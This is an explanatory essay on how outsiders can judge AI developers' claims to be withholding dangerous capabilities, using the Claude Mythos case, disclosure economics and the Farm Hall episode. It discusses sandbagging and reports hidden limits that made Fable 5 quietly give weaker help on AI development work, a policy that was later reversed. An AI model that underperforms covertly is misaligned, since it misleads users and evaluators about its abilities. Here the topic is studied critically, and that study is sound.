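# How outsiders can verify that AI developers are deliberately withholding capabilities

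## What a claim of restraint asserts, and what else could explain it

AI companies sometimes announce that they have a system too dangerous to release. Anthropic, a leading American developer, did so on 7 April 2026 with its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write the code to exploit them. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, the company would not offer the model to the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous of these abilities, and in the meantime gave access to selected technology and security firms. Similar claims have followed. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest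 models could be released safely.

A developer withholds a capability when it has the capability, or could develop it, and chooses not to build, publish, release or use it. Outsiders usually cannot run the model, so they have to judge a claim of withholding from other evidence.

A model is a program that works from a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does better at its tasks. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance, because a careless test can miss an ability the model has. Developers usually report their evaluations in a system card, which describes a model's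 abilities, risks and safety testing.

Taken at face value, Anthropic's announcement asserts that Mythos Preview had the hacking skills the company described and that Anthropic could have released it. It also asserts that Anthropic decided against release while it still had the choice, and that the danger was the deciding reason.

### Building, publishing, releasing and using

A developer can hold back at one stage and not at others. It can decline to train a model, as some of the people Mills interviewed wanted. This is the hardest kind of restraint to check because there is no model to test. It can also train a model and say nothing about it, describe it publicly without releasing it to customers, or keep it from customers while its own staff use it every day. An internal model is one that a company has trained and may use itself but has not released.

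Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general commercial release but held back little else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to about 245 pages and was the company's first for a model without such a release. Staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. A spokesperson later conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

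Even the restriction on release was partial, since some fifty organisations could use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page for the access programme, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 further organisations. The price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover such use.

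How much a company has withheld also depends on what it would otherwise have done. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It had tried the model internally and with a very small outside group, and chose the restricted launch after hearing their feedback. If Anthropic never planned a general release, the April decision held back less than the headlines suggested.

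### Three questions, and how answers get crossed

To assess a claim of restraint, an outsider needs to establish whether the company had the capability, whether it decided at the time to withhold it, and whether the stated reason was the deciding one.

A company's claim of restraint can be right about what its model can do but wrong about why the model is being withheld, or the reverse. The company may have a powerful model and withhold it because it lacks the hardware to offer it to users. It may also withhold a model out of sincere fear but overestimate what the model can do.

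Commentators on Mythos Preview often mistook evidence on one of these points for evidence on another. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the widely used software curl, concluded that the model was no breakthrough over other modern AI tools at finding security flaws. Whatschat's *curl Creator Dismisses Anthropic's Mythos AI as Overhyped* (2026) reports that he also called the excitement around it "primarily marketing". A finding about the model's ability does not establish a marketing motive, because a company can overrate its product without setting out to advertise it.

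People who took Anthropic's side, in turn, answered doubts about its motives with evidence of the model's capability. The Decoder, a technology news site, recalled that some researchers had dismissed OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as a publicity stunt, and wrote that this time there was "real evidence on the table", namely thousands of software vulnerabilities. That evidence is a good answer to doubts about the model's skill, but it doesn't rule out a stunt, since a company can stage one with a capable model too. Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that he could accept that the model was better at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the cautious roll-out "was justified". Whether caution was wise is a fourth question, because a decision can be right on safety grounds even if the people who made it had other reasons.

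Timing and motive are also easy to confuse, but there is unusually good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the hacking rationale on 7 April, the day of the announcement. On 26 March, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. The draft already described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and set out a cautious release that would begin with defenders.

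The same draft leaves the motive open. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes its description of the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and its promise to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The draft therefore mentioned both danger and cost before anyone outside the company had asked for a reason. Anthropic described the leaked files as early drafts of content it was considering for publication, so they record what the company meant to tell the public and carry less weight than private minutes of the decision would.

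### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is inability. The model may not exist, may not do what the company says, or may do it too unreliably to sell. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had argued that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was serious because it meant giving up an enormous amount of revenue. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, objects that he had not considered that the company might be building excitement for an unready model before selling shares to the public. Withholding the model was expensive only if it was ready to sell, since announcing an unready model would have cost the company next to nothing.

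A second possible explanation is a shortage of computing power. Large models run on scarce, costly chips, so a company can have a working model but too few chips to serve everyone who would pay for it. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that sceptics suspected such a shortage was behind Anthropic's restriction, which the company attributed purely to safety. The system card's wording is a little looser, describing the decision as "largely due to" the model's cyber capabilities.

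Several sources pointed to computing power, but they were not all independent. The Edge Singapore carried a Bloomberg report on a memo in which OpenAI suggested to its investors that limited capacity may have shaped the Mythos decision. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same investors, and its memo cited Thompson's newsletter for this point, so it adds a rival's endorsement but no new observation. The White House is a better source, although its own relations with Anthropic were poor. When Anthropic proposed to widen access to about 120 organisations, officials objected on security grounds. *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (The Star, 2026) adds that they reportedly also feared the company lacked the capacity to do so without hampering the government's own use. Together with the leaked remark about expense, this makes it likely that the constraint was real,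 but it does not show that the constraint determined the decision in April.

Commercial strategy and publicity could also explain the restraint, and the timing of the public release gives this explanation some support. Anthropic released a version of the model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, just over a week after it had filed confidentially for a share listing, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Thompson thinks that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about safety, and that their safety policies have also repeatedly been good for business. If he is right, it may not be possible to say which motive decided the matter, because the leaders never had to choose between the two.

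Law and politics can also take a model off the market. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and to the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company disagreed with the order and could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Someone who knew only that an allegedly dangerous model was unavailable in mid-June might have credited Anthropic with restraint, when the company was trying to get the model back on sale.

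The last rival explanation is after-the-fact justification, in which a party first claims restraint once it has a failure or delay to explain. The standard historical suspects are the German nuclear physicists whom Britain interned at Farm Hall in 1945, after Germany had failed to build an atomic bomb. Unlike the other explanations, this one can combine with any of the rest. For example, a company that was short of chips in March may claim in May that it was being prudent. Evidence with a firm early date, such as the leaked Mythos draft, is the natural defence against this kind of justification.

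A party may also deny a capability that it has, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, which it developed partly under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. An AI developer that does this gains if outsiders underrate its model, so it has a reason to do badly on tests, whereas a company that boasts of restraint gains if they overrate it. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, whether the model or its developer causes it.

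Something close to the mirror case has happened in AI. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5, as quoted by Stratechery, that the model would give less effective help to anyone using it to develop advanced language models, and that the safeguards limiting this help "will not be visible to the user". It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in writing, so it was not denying the limit. But a customer doing such work could not have told a limited answer from the model's best one, and a tester in that field would have measured the model's limited performance instead of its full ability. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the reversal a day after launch. Under the revised policy, Fable 5 openly passes such requests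 to a weaker model.

### How much a piece of evidence should move belief

Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only so far as one of them makes it more likely than the other does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, puts this exactly:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if the capability exists ÷ probability of the evidence if it does not)

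As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a certain dangerous capability. The developer then announces that it has the capability and is withholding it. Suppose the developer is 60% likely to announce this if it has the capability and 50% likely if it doesn't, since it would enjoy the attention either way. The announcement is then 1.2 times as likely if the capability exists (0.60 ÷ 0.50), so the outsider's odds rise from 1:1 to 1.2:1, or from 50% to about 55%.

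Suppose an independent body now tests the model, and the model passes. Assume that a model with the capability passes 90% of the time, since elicitation sometimes fails, and that a model without it passes 5% of the time, perhaps because the test questions were in its training data. A pass by a model without the capability is a false positive, because it wrongly suggests a hidden ability. A pass is 18 times as likely (0.90 ÷ 0.05) if the model has the capability, which raises the odds that it does to 21.6 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the model had failed, the probability would have dropped to about 11%.

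This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the developer ran many tests and published only the flattering ones, a published pass would be far more likely even if the model lacked the capability. If that chance were 45% instead of 5%, the ratio would fall from 18 to 2, and belief would reach only about 71%.

The test provides evidence only about whether the capability exists. Suppose it does, and the outsider wants to know whether the developer held the model back because it feared misuse or because it was short of chips. A capable model passes the test 90% of the time in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and the outsider learns nothing about the motive from the test.

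The same reasoning applies to the public release in June, which Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, treated as exposing the April warning as publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that a model too dangerous for the public in April was on sale two months later with "some guardrails" added, just as customers were beginning to cut their AI budgets. A company that had wanted publicity all along might do that, but so might one that had meant what it said. In the April announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted at the time, Anthropic ruled out general release of Mythos Preview itself but aimed eventually to make models of its class widely available, once safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. Fable 5 came with such safeguards. It hands risky requests in fields such as hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according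 to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The speed of the change somewhat supports Marcus's view, since Graham had expected other companies to need six to eighteen months to catch up, and defenders were supposed to use that time as a head start. But the release is consistent with both accounts, so it can't settle which is right. A record from before April of how Anthropic weighed hacking risk against the cost of serving the model would be better evidence.

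## What economic theory says about silence and costly signals

Anthropic announced its restraint, but a developer can also withhold a capability without saying so, leaving outsiders with only its silence to interpret. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their customers or managers know more than their shareholders. In some of their models, outsiders can infer the hidden information from the silence, while in others they learn very little.

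### When silence gives a party away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may print any true label, such as "at least six apples", or no label, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

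A seller with a full box of 100 apples will print that number, because buyers who saw a vaguer label would suspect there were fewer and pay less. Buyers can therefore assume that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 has reason to print that number too. The same reasoning applies at 98 and all the way down. Only the seller of an empty box gains nothing from a label, so buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen even when buyers have no experience of the seller, as long as they ask why someone with good news would keep quiet.

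Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misstate them. He also pointed out that the result depends on strong assumptions. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which outsiders can rarely do with an AI developer.

For silence to be informative, the silent party must also lose something by it. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of this literature by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), describes a receiver who can only accept or reject. For example, if an employer would hire the average applicant at a fixed wage without proof of ability, even the best applicant has no reason to offer any. A developer whose investors and customers are already satisfied may be in a similar position.

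### When outsiders do not know whether there is anything to hide

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One of his answers was that some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell them apart from managers who are withholding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected and developed his analysis and found that managers disclose only part of what they know.

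People can often prove that they have an ability, but not that they lack it. Ben-Porath and colleagues use the example of a pianist, who can prove the skill by playing a sonata. Banging on the keys doesn't prove a lack of skill, because a good pianist could do that too. An AI developer can likewise demonstrate that its model has a skill, but if the demonstration fails, the skill could be either missing or hidden.

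A standard example shows how much investors can infer from silence in Dye's model. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and there is a 50% chance that its manager knows the value and can prove it. Investors price the company at its expected value, and the manager wants the highest possible price.

Let T be the price investors put on a company whose manager says nothing. An informed manager discloses a value above T and conceals one below it. The silent group therefore contains all the uninformed managers, who are half of the total and whose companies are worth 0.5 on average. It also contains the informed managers with values below T, who are T/2 of the total and whose companies are worth T/2 on average. The price of silence has to equal the average value of the whole group:

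T = (½ × ½ + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (½ + T/2)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A manager who knows the company is worth 0.3 does better to keep quiet, since investors will then price it at 0.414. About 71% of managers say nothing, and only 29% of those are hiding anything.

The result depends on how likely investors think it is that the manager is informed. The general formula that Smith gives in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford University, yields these figures for the same example:

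| Chance that the manager is informed | Value above which the manager discloses | Share of silent managers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% |

At 99% the result is close to that of the apple boxes. Evidence that an AI developer has run a certain test therefore makes its silence about the result more telling, even if no outsider has seen the result. Long silences can also be more telling than short ones. In a model by Hyun Song Shin that Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, investors grow more suspicious over time because the manager has had more chances to learn how a project turned out.

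### When the secret is an achievement

In the economic models discussed so far, the silent party is hiding bad news. A developer that withholds a powerful AI model is instead hiding something that would impress its customers and investors. Anyone who applied Dye's model directly would take the developer's silence as evidence that the developer had nothing impressive, and would miss the developers that were holding back.

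Whether a capability is good or bad news depends on the audience. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, companies often publish capability test results to help sell their models, while reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. A model's skill at hacking is both a capability and a risk, so a company has a reason to hide it if it is worried about liability and to publicize it if it is looking for investors.

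The obvious reason for a developer to keep quiet about an achievement is that disclosure is costly, but the cost has to be higher for better news. If disclosing costs a fixed 0.1 in the example above and every manager is informed, managers with values above 0.2 still disclose, so silence still means bad news. Smith cites work by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news provokes a competitor into a harmful response. Firms may then disclose only moderate values, so a silent firm may be doing very badly or very well.

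*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In the model, a laboratory has proof that a capability is dangerous and can warn the public. A warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it warns less often.

For example, suppose half of the laboratories with such proof are advanced. Issuing a warning is worth 2 units to any of them, and the cost of preparing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 units. A rival speeds up after half of all warnings. When that happens, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 1 unit to the rival and warns only if preparation costs less than 1 unit, which happens 20% of the time. A less advanced laboratory expects to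 lose half a unit and warns 30% of the time. Advanced laboratories then make up 40% of those that warn and 53% of those that keep quiet.

The gap is small, but it is the reverse of Dye's, since here the silent group is the stronger one. This result depends on rivals speeding up when they learn of a lead. Ding notes that if the lead were too big to close, the news would discourage them instead, and the incentive to withhold would reverse. His model also assumes that a warning proves only the danger, whereas Anthropic published performance figures alongside its April announcement.

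People may also withhold good news to protect their reputations. Harbaugh and To (2005) argue that among people with a given piece of good news, the weakest are the most eager to share it, so announcing it can make someone look mediocre. They suggest that having a third party disclose the news can help.

### Signals that cost something

Dishonest parties can make the same claims as honest ones, so economists look for actions that only an honest party would find worthwhile. The classic account is Michael Spence's 1973 article on job markets, which, as Milgrom summarises it, treats higher education as a way for talented workers to signal their talent. Suppose employers pay 2 units to workers with a degree and 1 unit to everyone else, and that earning a degree takes effort equivalent to 0.75 units of pay for talented workers and 1.5 for others. Talented workers gain from the degree, since 2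 minus 0.75 is more than 1, and the others would lose by it. The degree then reveals talent, even if it teaches nothing, because talented workers can earn it with less effort.

Withholding a model is poor proof of capability, because such a signal should cost less to developers that have the capability, and withholding costs least to a developer with nothing to sell. Once outsiders have established in some other way that the model works, they can learn something about the developer's motive from its decision to withhold, because a developer that cares about misuse has more reason to accept the lost sales than one that cares only about profit. Even then, a chip shortage can make withholding cheap for a company with no safety concerns.

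*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied costly signalling to AI policy. It used four types of cost that Quek (2021) distinguished in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

A party ties its hands when it makes a promise that will be costly to break. For example, a developer might stake its reputation on a public promise not to release a model before it passes a certain test. A sunk cost is one that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover, such as the cost of building a testing facility. Instalment costs are spread over time, such as the sales a developer loses each month it keeps a working model off the market. CSET classed Anthropic's early delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as an instalment cost. The sender also pays a reducible cost at the start, but can recoup some of it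 through what it does later. Research into how a model works is an example, because it may eventually improve the product.

Tied hands are the easiest of these to offer, but they may also be the easiest to doubt. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had the decisive advantage, and then break its word if the gain outweighed the damage to its reputation. A sincere government might also change its mind, or lose power to people who never agreed with the promise. Companies present the same difficulties. The penalty for breaking a promise may stay much the same while the model it covers becomes far more valuable, and a new chief executive may not share their predecessor's fears.

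### When the warning is also an advertisement

When a developer says it has built a dangerously powerful model, it also advertises the model's power. Suppose it loses $100 million in sales by withholding the model, but the announcement brings in $150 million in extra investment and future business. The developer comes out $50 million ahead, and a company that didn't care about safety would have done the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had this sort of thing in mind when he called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", a remark that Ding quotes.

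Such warnings are not necessarily profitable. They can bring lawsuits, government restrictions and faster competition, and investors who suspect a bluff may not reward the company. The net cost could be positive or negative, and outsiders usually lack the figures to tell which.

A successful outside test may even strengthen this objection, because a confirmed capability is better advertising than a doubtful one. Ding shows that if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, its willingness to accept what it loses by warning implies that the warning reduces that risk, even after allowing for the rival's response. This no longer follows if the laboratory also receives outside rewards, and publicity is plausibly such a reward.

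A developer that holds back silently avoids the suspicion that its restraint is advertising, but also gets no credit. Publicised restraint is more informative if it continues after the headlines fade, because a company with a working model and enough chips keeps losing sales every month while the benefit from its announcement shrinks.

### What Georgy Flerov could infer from missing papers

Silence has occasionally been very informative, most famously in nuclear physics. Physicists at first openly discussed the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results secret, and Enrico Fermi at first answered "Nuts!" But in 1940 American physicists began to hold back their fission papers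 voluntarily, before the government imposed secrecy.

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split spontaneously. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet programme.

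Flerov was more like Grossman's apple buyer than Dye's investor. He knew that these physicists had been studying fission and publishing their results, so it was unlikely that they all had nothing to report. The war might have taken them away from their laboratories, but that innocent explanation was weaker for the Americans, whose country did not enter the war until December 1941, well after the papers had stopped.

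*History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* records that during the war many Soviet fission researchers joined the army, the leading institutes moved east and the research stopped for a time. A foreign physicist who read Soviet journals as Flerov read Western ones could have inferred a secret bomb project even though the work had been suspended.

Flerov could infer that foreign scientists were probably concealing fission research, likely because of its military use. He could not infer how large the projects were, which designs they were pursuing or whether they would succeed. Nobody had a bomb in 1942, so the silence was evidence of an effort and not of a capability. He also could not use it to distinguish the American project, which produced a bomb three years later, from the unsuccessful German one.

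Soviet scientists had in some ways learned more from published papers, which explained how a chain reaction might work, than they could from missing ones. In February 1941, the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already argued for military use of atomic energy, citing recent papers of this kind that had mostly appeared abroad.

Stalin's government did not have to rely on Flerov's reasoning, because it also had spies. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. In October 1944, Merkulov, the head of state security, wrote in his *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* that his agency was still trying to learn more about uranium work abroad. Flerov himself travelled to Germany in 1945 on a mission to investigate the German project,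 according to the Nuclear Museum's timeline of his life.

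## Claims made after the event: Farm Hall and the DES cipher

Like Flerov, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos was also investigating the German nuclear project in 1945. It had followed the armies into Germany and arrested the leading scientists. Germany had not built an atomic bomb, and some of these men soon said this was because they had not wanted Hitler to have one, which reflected better on them than failure would have. They first said so after an American bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, so historians have had to ask whether they had really held back or were making excuses for having failed.

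### How the Lesart took shape

Britain held ten of the scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was the most prestigious of them, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was his younger colleague and friend. Otto Hahn had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann. Walther Gerlach had run the project since late 1943, with Kurt Diebner, a physicist from the army's weapons office, as his assistant. Max von Laue had done no fission research.

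Before Hiroshima, the prisoners believed they were ahead of the Allies and wanted credit for it. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, quotes a June 1945 report by Major T. H. Rittner, the British officer in charge of the prisoners. Heisenberg had told Rittner that their experiments had advanced much further than the captured documents suggested.

Rittner told Hahn about the bombing shortly before dinner on 6 August, and Hahn told the others. Heisenberg doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. The BBC's official announcement at nine o'clock ended that doubt. *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy's annotated selection from the transcripts, traces the claim of restraint to the conversation that followed. Weizsäcker said he believed they had not built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to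 do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe that, but was thankful they had not succeeded.

Weizsäcker offered other explanations the same evening, according to the extracts that The New York Review of Books published in 1992: that an earlier start might have produced a bomb by the winter of 1944–45, that the scientists themselves had called it impossible, and that the Allies would have smashed the factories anyway. By the next day he had an account for posterity, in which the Germans had developed a peaceful reactor under Hitler while the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war". The Germans' reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, and the Americans had had a working one since December 1942.

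Heisenberg and Gerlach then drafted a memorandum, which all ten men signed on 8 August after some difficulties. In Walker's translation, its key passage gives a practical reason for not building a bomb and no moral one. The passage states that by the end of 1941 the scientists had found that nuclear energy could drive machines, but that Germany did not appear to have the technical means to make a bomb.

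The account became known as the *Lesart*, German for a reading or version, because Laue used that word in a 1959 letter. He recalled that his colleagues had worked it out in conversation at the table, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. It held that the physicists had not wanted a bomb, either because they could not finish one during the war or because they did not want one at all. Only the second version is a claim of restraint, since the first is about feasibility.

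Laue added that he had heard nobody mention an ethical point of view. Yet on 7 August 1945, the day after Hiroshima, he had written to his son that, besides thinking a bomb impossible in the near future, "basically none of us" had wanted to put such a weapon into Hitler's hands. This is the stronger form of the Lesart, and historians often treat Laue as the witness against it.

### Rival accounts of the missing bomb

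Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of Alsos, published his account in 1947. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), he argued that the Germans had failed because they misunderstood the physics, and that they had invented the Lesart to rationalise the failure.

The journalist Robert Jungk, who had interviewed Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, took the opposite view in a 1956 bestseller that portrayed the physicists as conspiring to keep the bomb from Hitler. Late in life he admitted that the book was an example of "wishful thinking in history". Gottstein, a physicist who worked under Heisenberg for years and defends him, writes that Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler. Jungk printed the complimentary part of this letter in his Danish edition and left out the rest. Thomas Powers nevertheless went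 further than Jungk in 1993, arguing that Heisenberg had deliberately killed the project.

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in his 1998 book that Heisenberg had no scruples about building a bomb and would certainly have built one if he could, but that from 1940 onwards he misjudged how much uranium it needed.

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, attributes Germany's failure to build a bomb mainly to a decision by the army. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* sets out this explanation. Until late 1941 Germany was winning and did not need a wonder weapon. When the conflict became a war of attrition, the army's weapons office asked its scientists how soon they could deliver nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take a lot of money and time. The office continued the research on a laboratory scale, and the state spent its money on rockets instead.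 On this account, the scientists did not obstruct the bomb, but most of them did not push for it as hard as they could have.

The German physicist Manfred Popp and his co-authors argue that this still credits the project with too much. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), they contend that the scientists never understood how a bomb would work, that nobody asked them to find out, and that Germany never started a bomb programme that could have failed. They put the project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, half of one per cent of the 2 billion spent on the V-2 rocket. They estimate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a determined effort begun by mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs in 1944.

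One episode is hard to reconcile with any of these accounts. According to PBS, a small group under Diebner, with Gerlach's support, tested some kind of nuclear device in the last months of the war. Nobody knows the device's exact form or whether it produced a nuclear reaction, and Popp and colleagues consider bombs of the proposed type impossible. If the test took place, at least two of the men who signed the memorandum had been trying to make a nuclear weapon of some sort.

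Jungk and Powers are right only if the physicists could have built a bomb, decided during the war not to, and did so for moral reasons. Goudsmit, Rose and Popp deny that the physicists could have built one, which would mean they had nothing to withhold. Walker is more open to the possibility that they had the ability in principle, but finds that the army made the decision on practical grounds.

### What the microphones caught

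Britain released the transcripts in 1992. The summary of *Myths of the German atom bomb* (Walker, 1992) said they could lay the controversy to rest, but Powers published his book a year later.

The transcripts are incomplete. The British recorded the conversations on shellac discs, wrote out the parts they thought important, and then resurfaced the discs for reuse. They were mainly interested in what the Germans knew about building bombs, so they often only summarised other subjects. The tone of voice is lost, and the German wording survives for only a few passages. In a private talk with Hahn, Heisenberg said of Hitler that he and his colleagues "did not want him to win". This is one of his plainest claims of restraint, and it survives only in the British summary of that talk.

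The recordings do have one great advantage over memoirs, because the speakers seem not to have known about them. In July Diebner wondered aloud whether the house had microphones. Heisenberg laughed and said that the British did not know "the real Gestapo methods". On the night of 6 August Gerlach told Hahn that they must not say in front of Englishmen that they ought to have tried harder, so the recordings include at least one man deciding what to keep from the Allies.

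But the men were also talking to each other, and they disagreed. Bagge, one of the younger physicists, told Diebner it was "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed, since that might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Bagge reminded Weizsäcker of a meeting in Berlin in September 1939 at which the physicists Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger had insisted that the work "must be done". Gerlach said they had never worked on a bomb, while Diebner said they had always expected to need two years to make one. As Physics Today points out, people can find a quotation to support almost any theory about the project.

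Claiming restraint was risky for the physicists because they had two audiences, the victors and the defeated Germans. Gerlach feared that Germans would regard the physicists as saboteurs and might even kill them, so it would have been dangerous to tell them that the physicists had held back. The memorandum's explanation, that a bomb had been out of reach, avoided this problem because it could offend neither audience. That is a reason to be wary of this explanation too, even though it is probably the closest to the truth.

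### Heisenberg's tons

The best evidence on whether the capability existed is a mistake about critical mass, the minimum amount of material needed for a nuclear explosion. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases about two more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. In a large enough lump, fission produces neutrons faster than they are lost, and the reaction grows. At the critical mass, the two rates are equal.

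Late on 6 August, when he already knew that the bomb was real, Heisenberg explained it to Hahn in a different way. He reasoned that a big explosion must split about 10²⁴ nuclei. If the number of neutrons doubles at each step, this takes about 80 steps, since 2⁸⁰ is roughly 10²⁴. He took a neutron to travel about 6 centimetres between collisions, in a random direction each time. The typical distance covered in such a random walk is the length of a step times the square root of the number of steps:

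6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

Heisenberg concluded that the lump needed a radius of 54 centimetres and would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy note that he got even the weight wrong, because a uranium sphere of that size weighs about 13 tons, 3 tons more than any bomber of the war could carry. His more basic error was requiring the lump to contain the whole 80-step walk. The reaction needs only enough neutrons to hit another nucleus before they escape, so the required radius is closer to the length of one step. Since mass grows with the cube of the radius, a radius nine times too large makes the lump more than 700 times too heavy.

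Heisenberg had no such trouble eight days later. He gave his fellow prisoners a lecture in which he balanced the neutrons properly and arrived at a radius of about 6 centimetres. Other figures from the war were also far below a ton:

| When | Source of the figure | Material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | Heisenberg, as the physicist Manfred von Ardenne recalled | a few kilograms |
| February 1942 | Anonymous report to the army's weapons office | 10–100 kg |
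| June 1942 | Heisenberg to Field Marshal Milch, by later accounts | the size of a pineapple |
| During the war | Heisenberg, as Hahn recalled at Farm Hall | 50 kg |
| 6 August 1945, at dinner | Heisenberg to his colleagues | tons |
| 6 August 1945, late evening | Heisenberg to Hahn | about a ton |
| 14 August 1945 | Heisenberg's lecture | 16 kg |

The true value for a bare sphere is between 50 and 60 kilograms, so the wartime report was roughly right. Somebody in the project had a usable estimate in 1942, whoever wrote the report. When Hahn challenged Heisenberg at dinner over the change from 50 kilograms to tons, Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself. Later he told Hahn that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235.

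Meyer and Schwarz propose in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (2015) that Heisenberg was hiding what he knew. They attribute the 1942 estimate to him, and suggest that he hoped to trade German expertise for concessions and kept quiet in case the British were listening. For the late-evening calculation, they think he chose a crude picture that a chemist like Hahn could follow.

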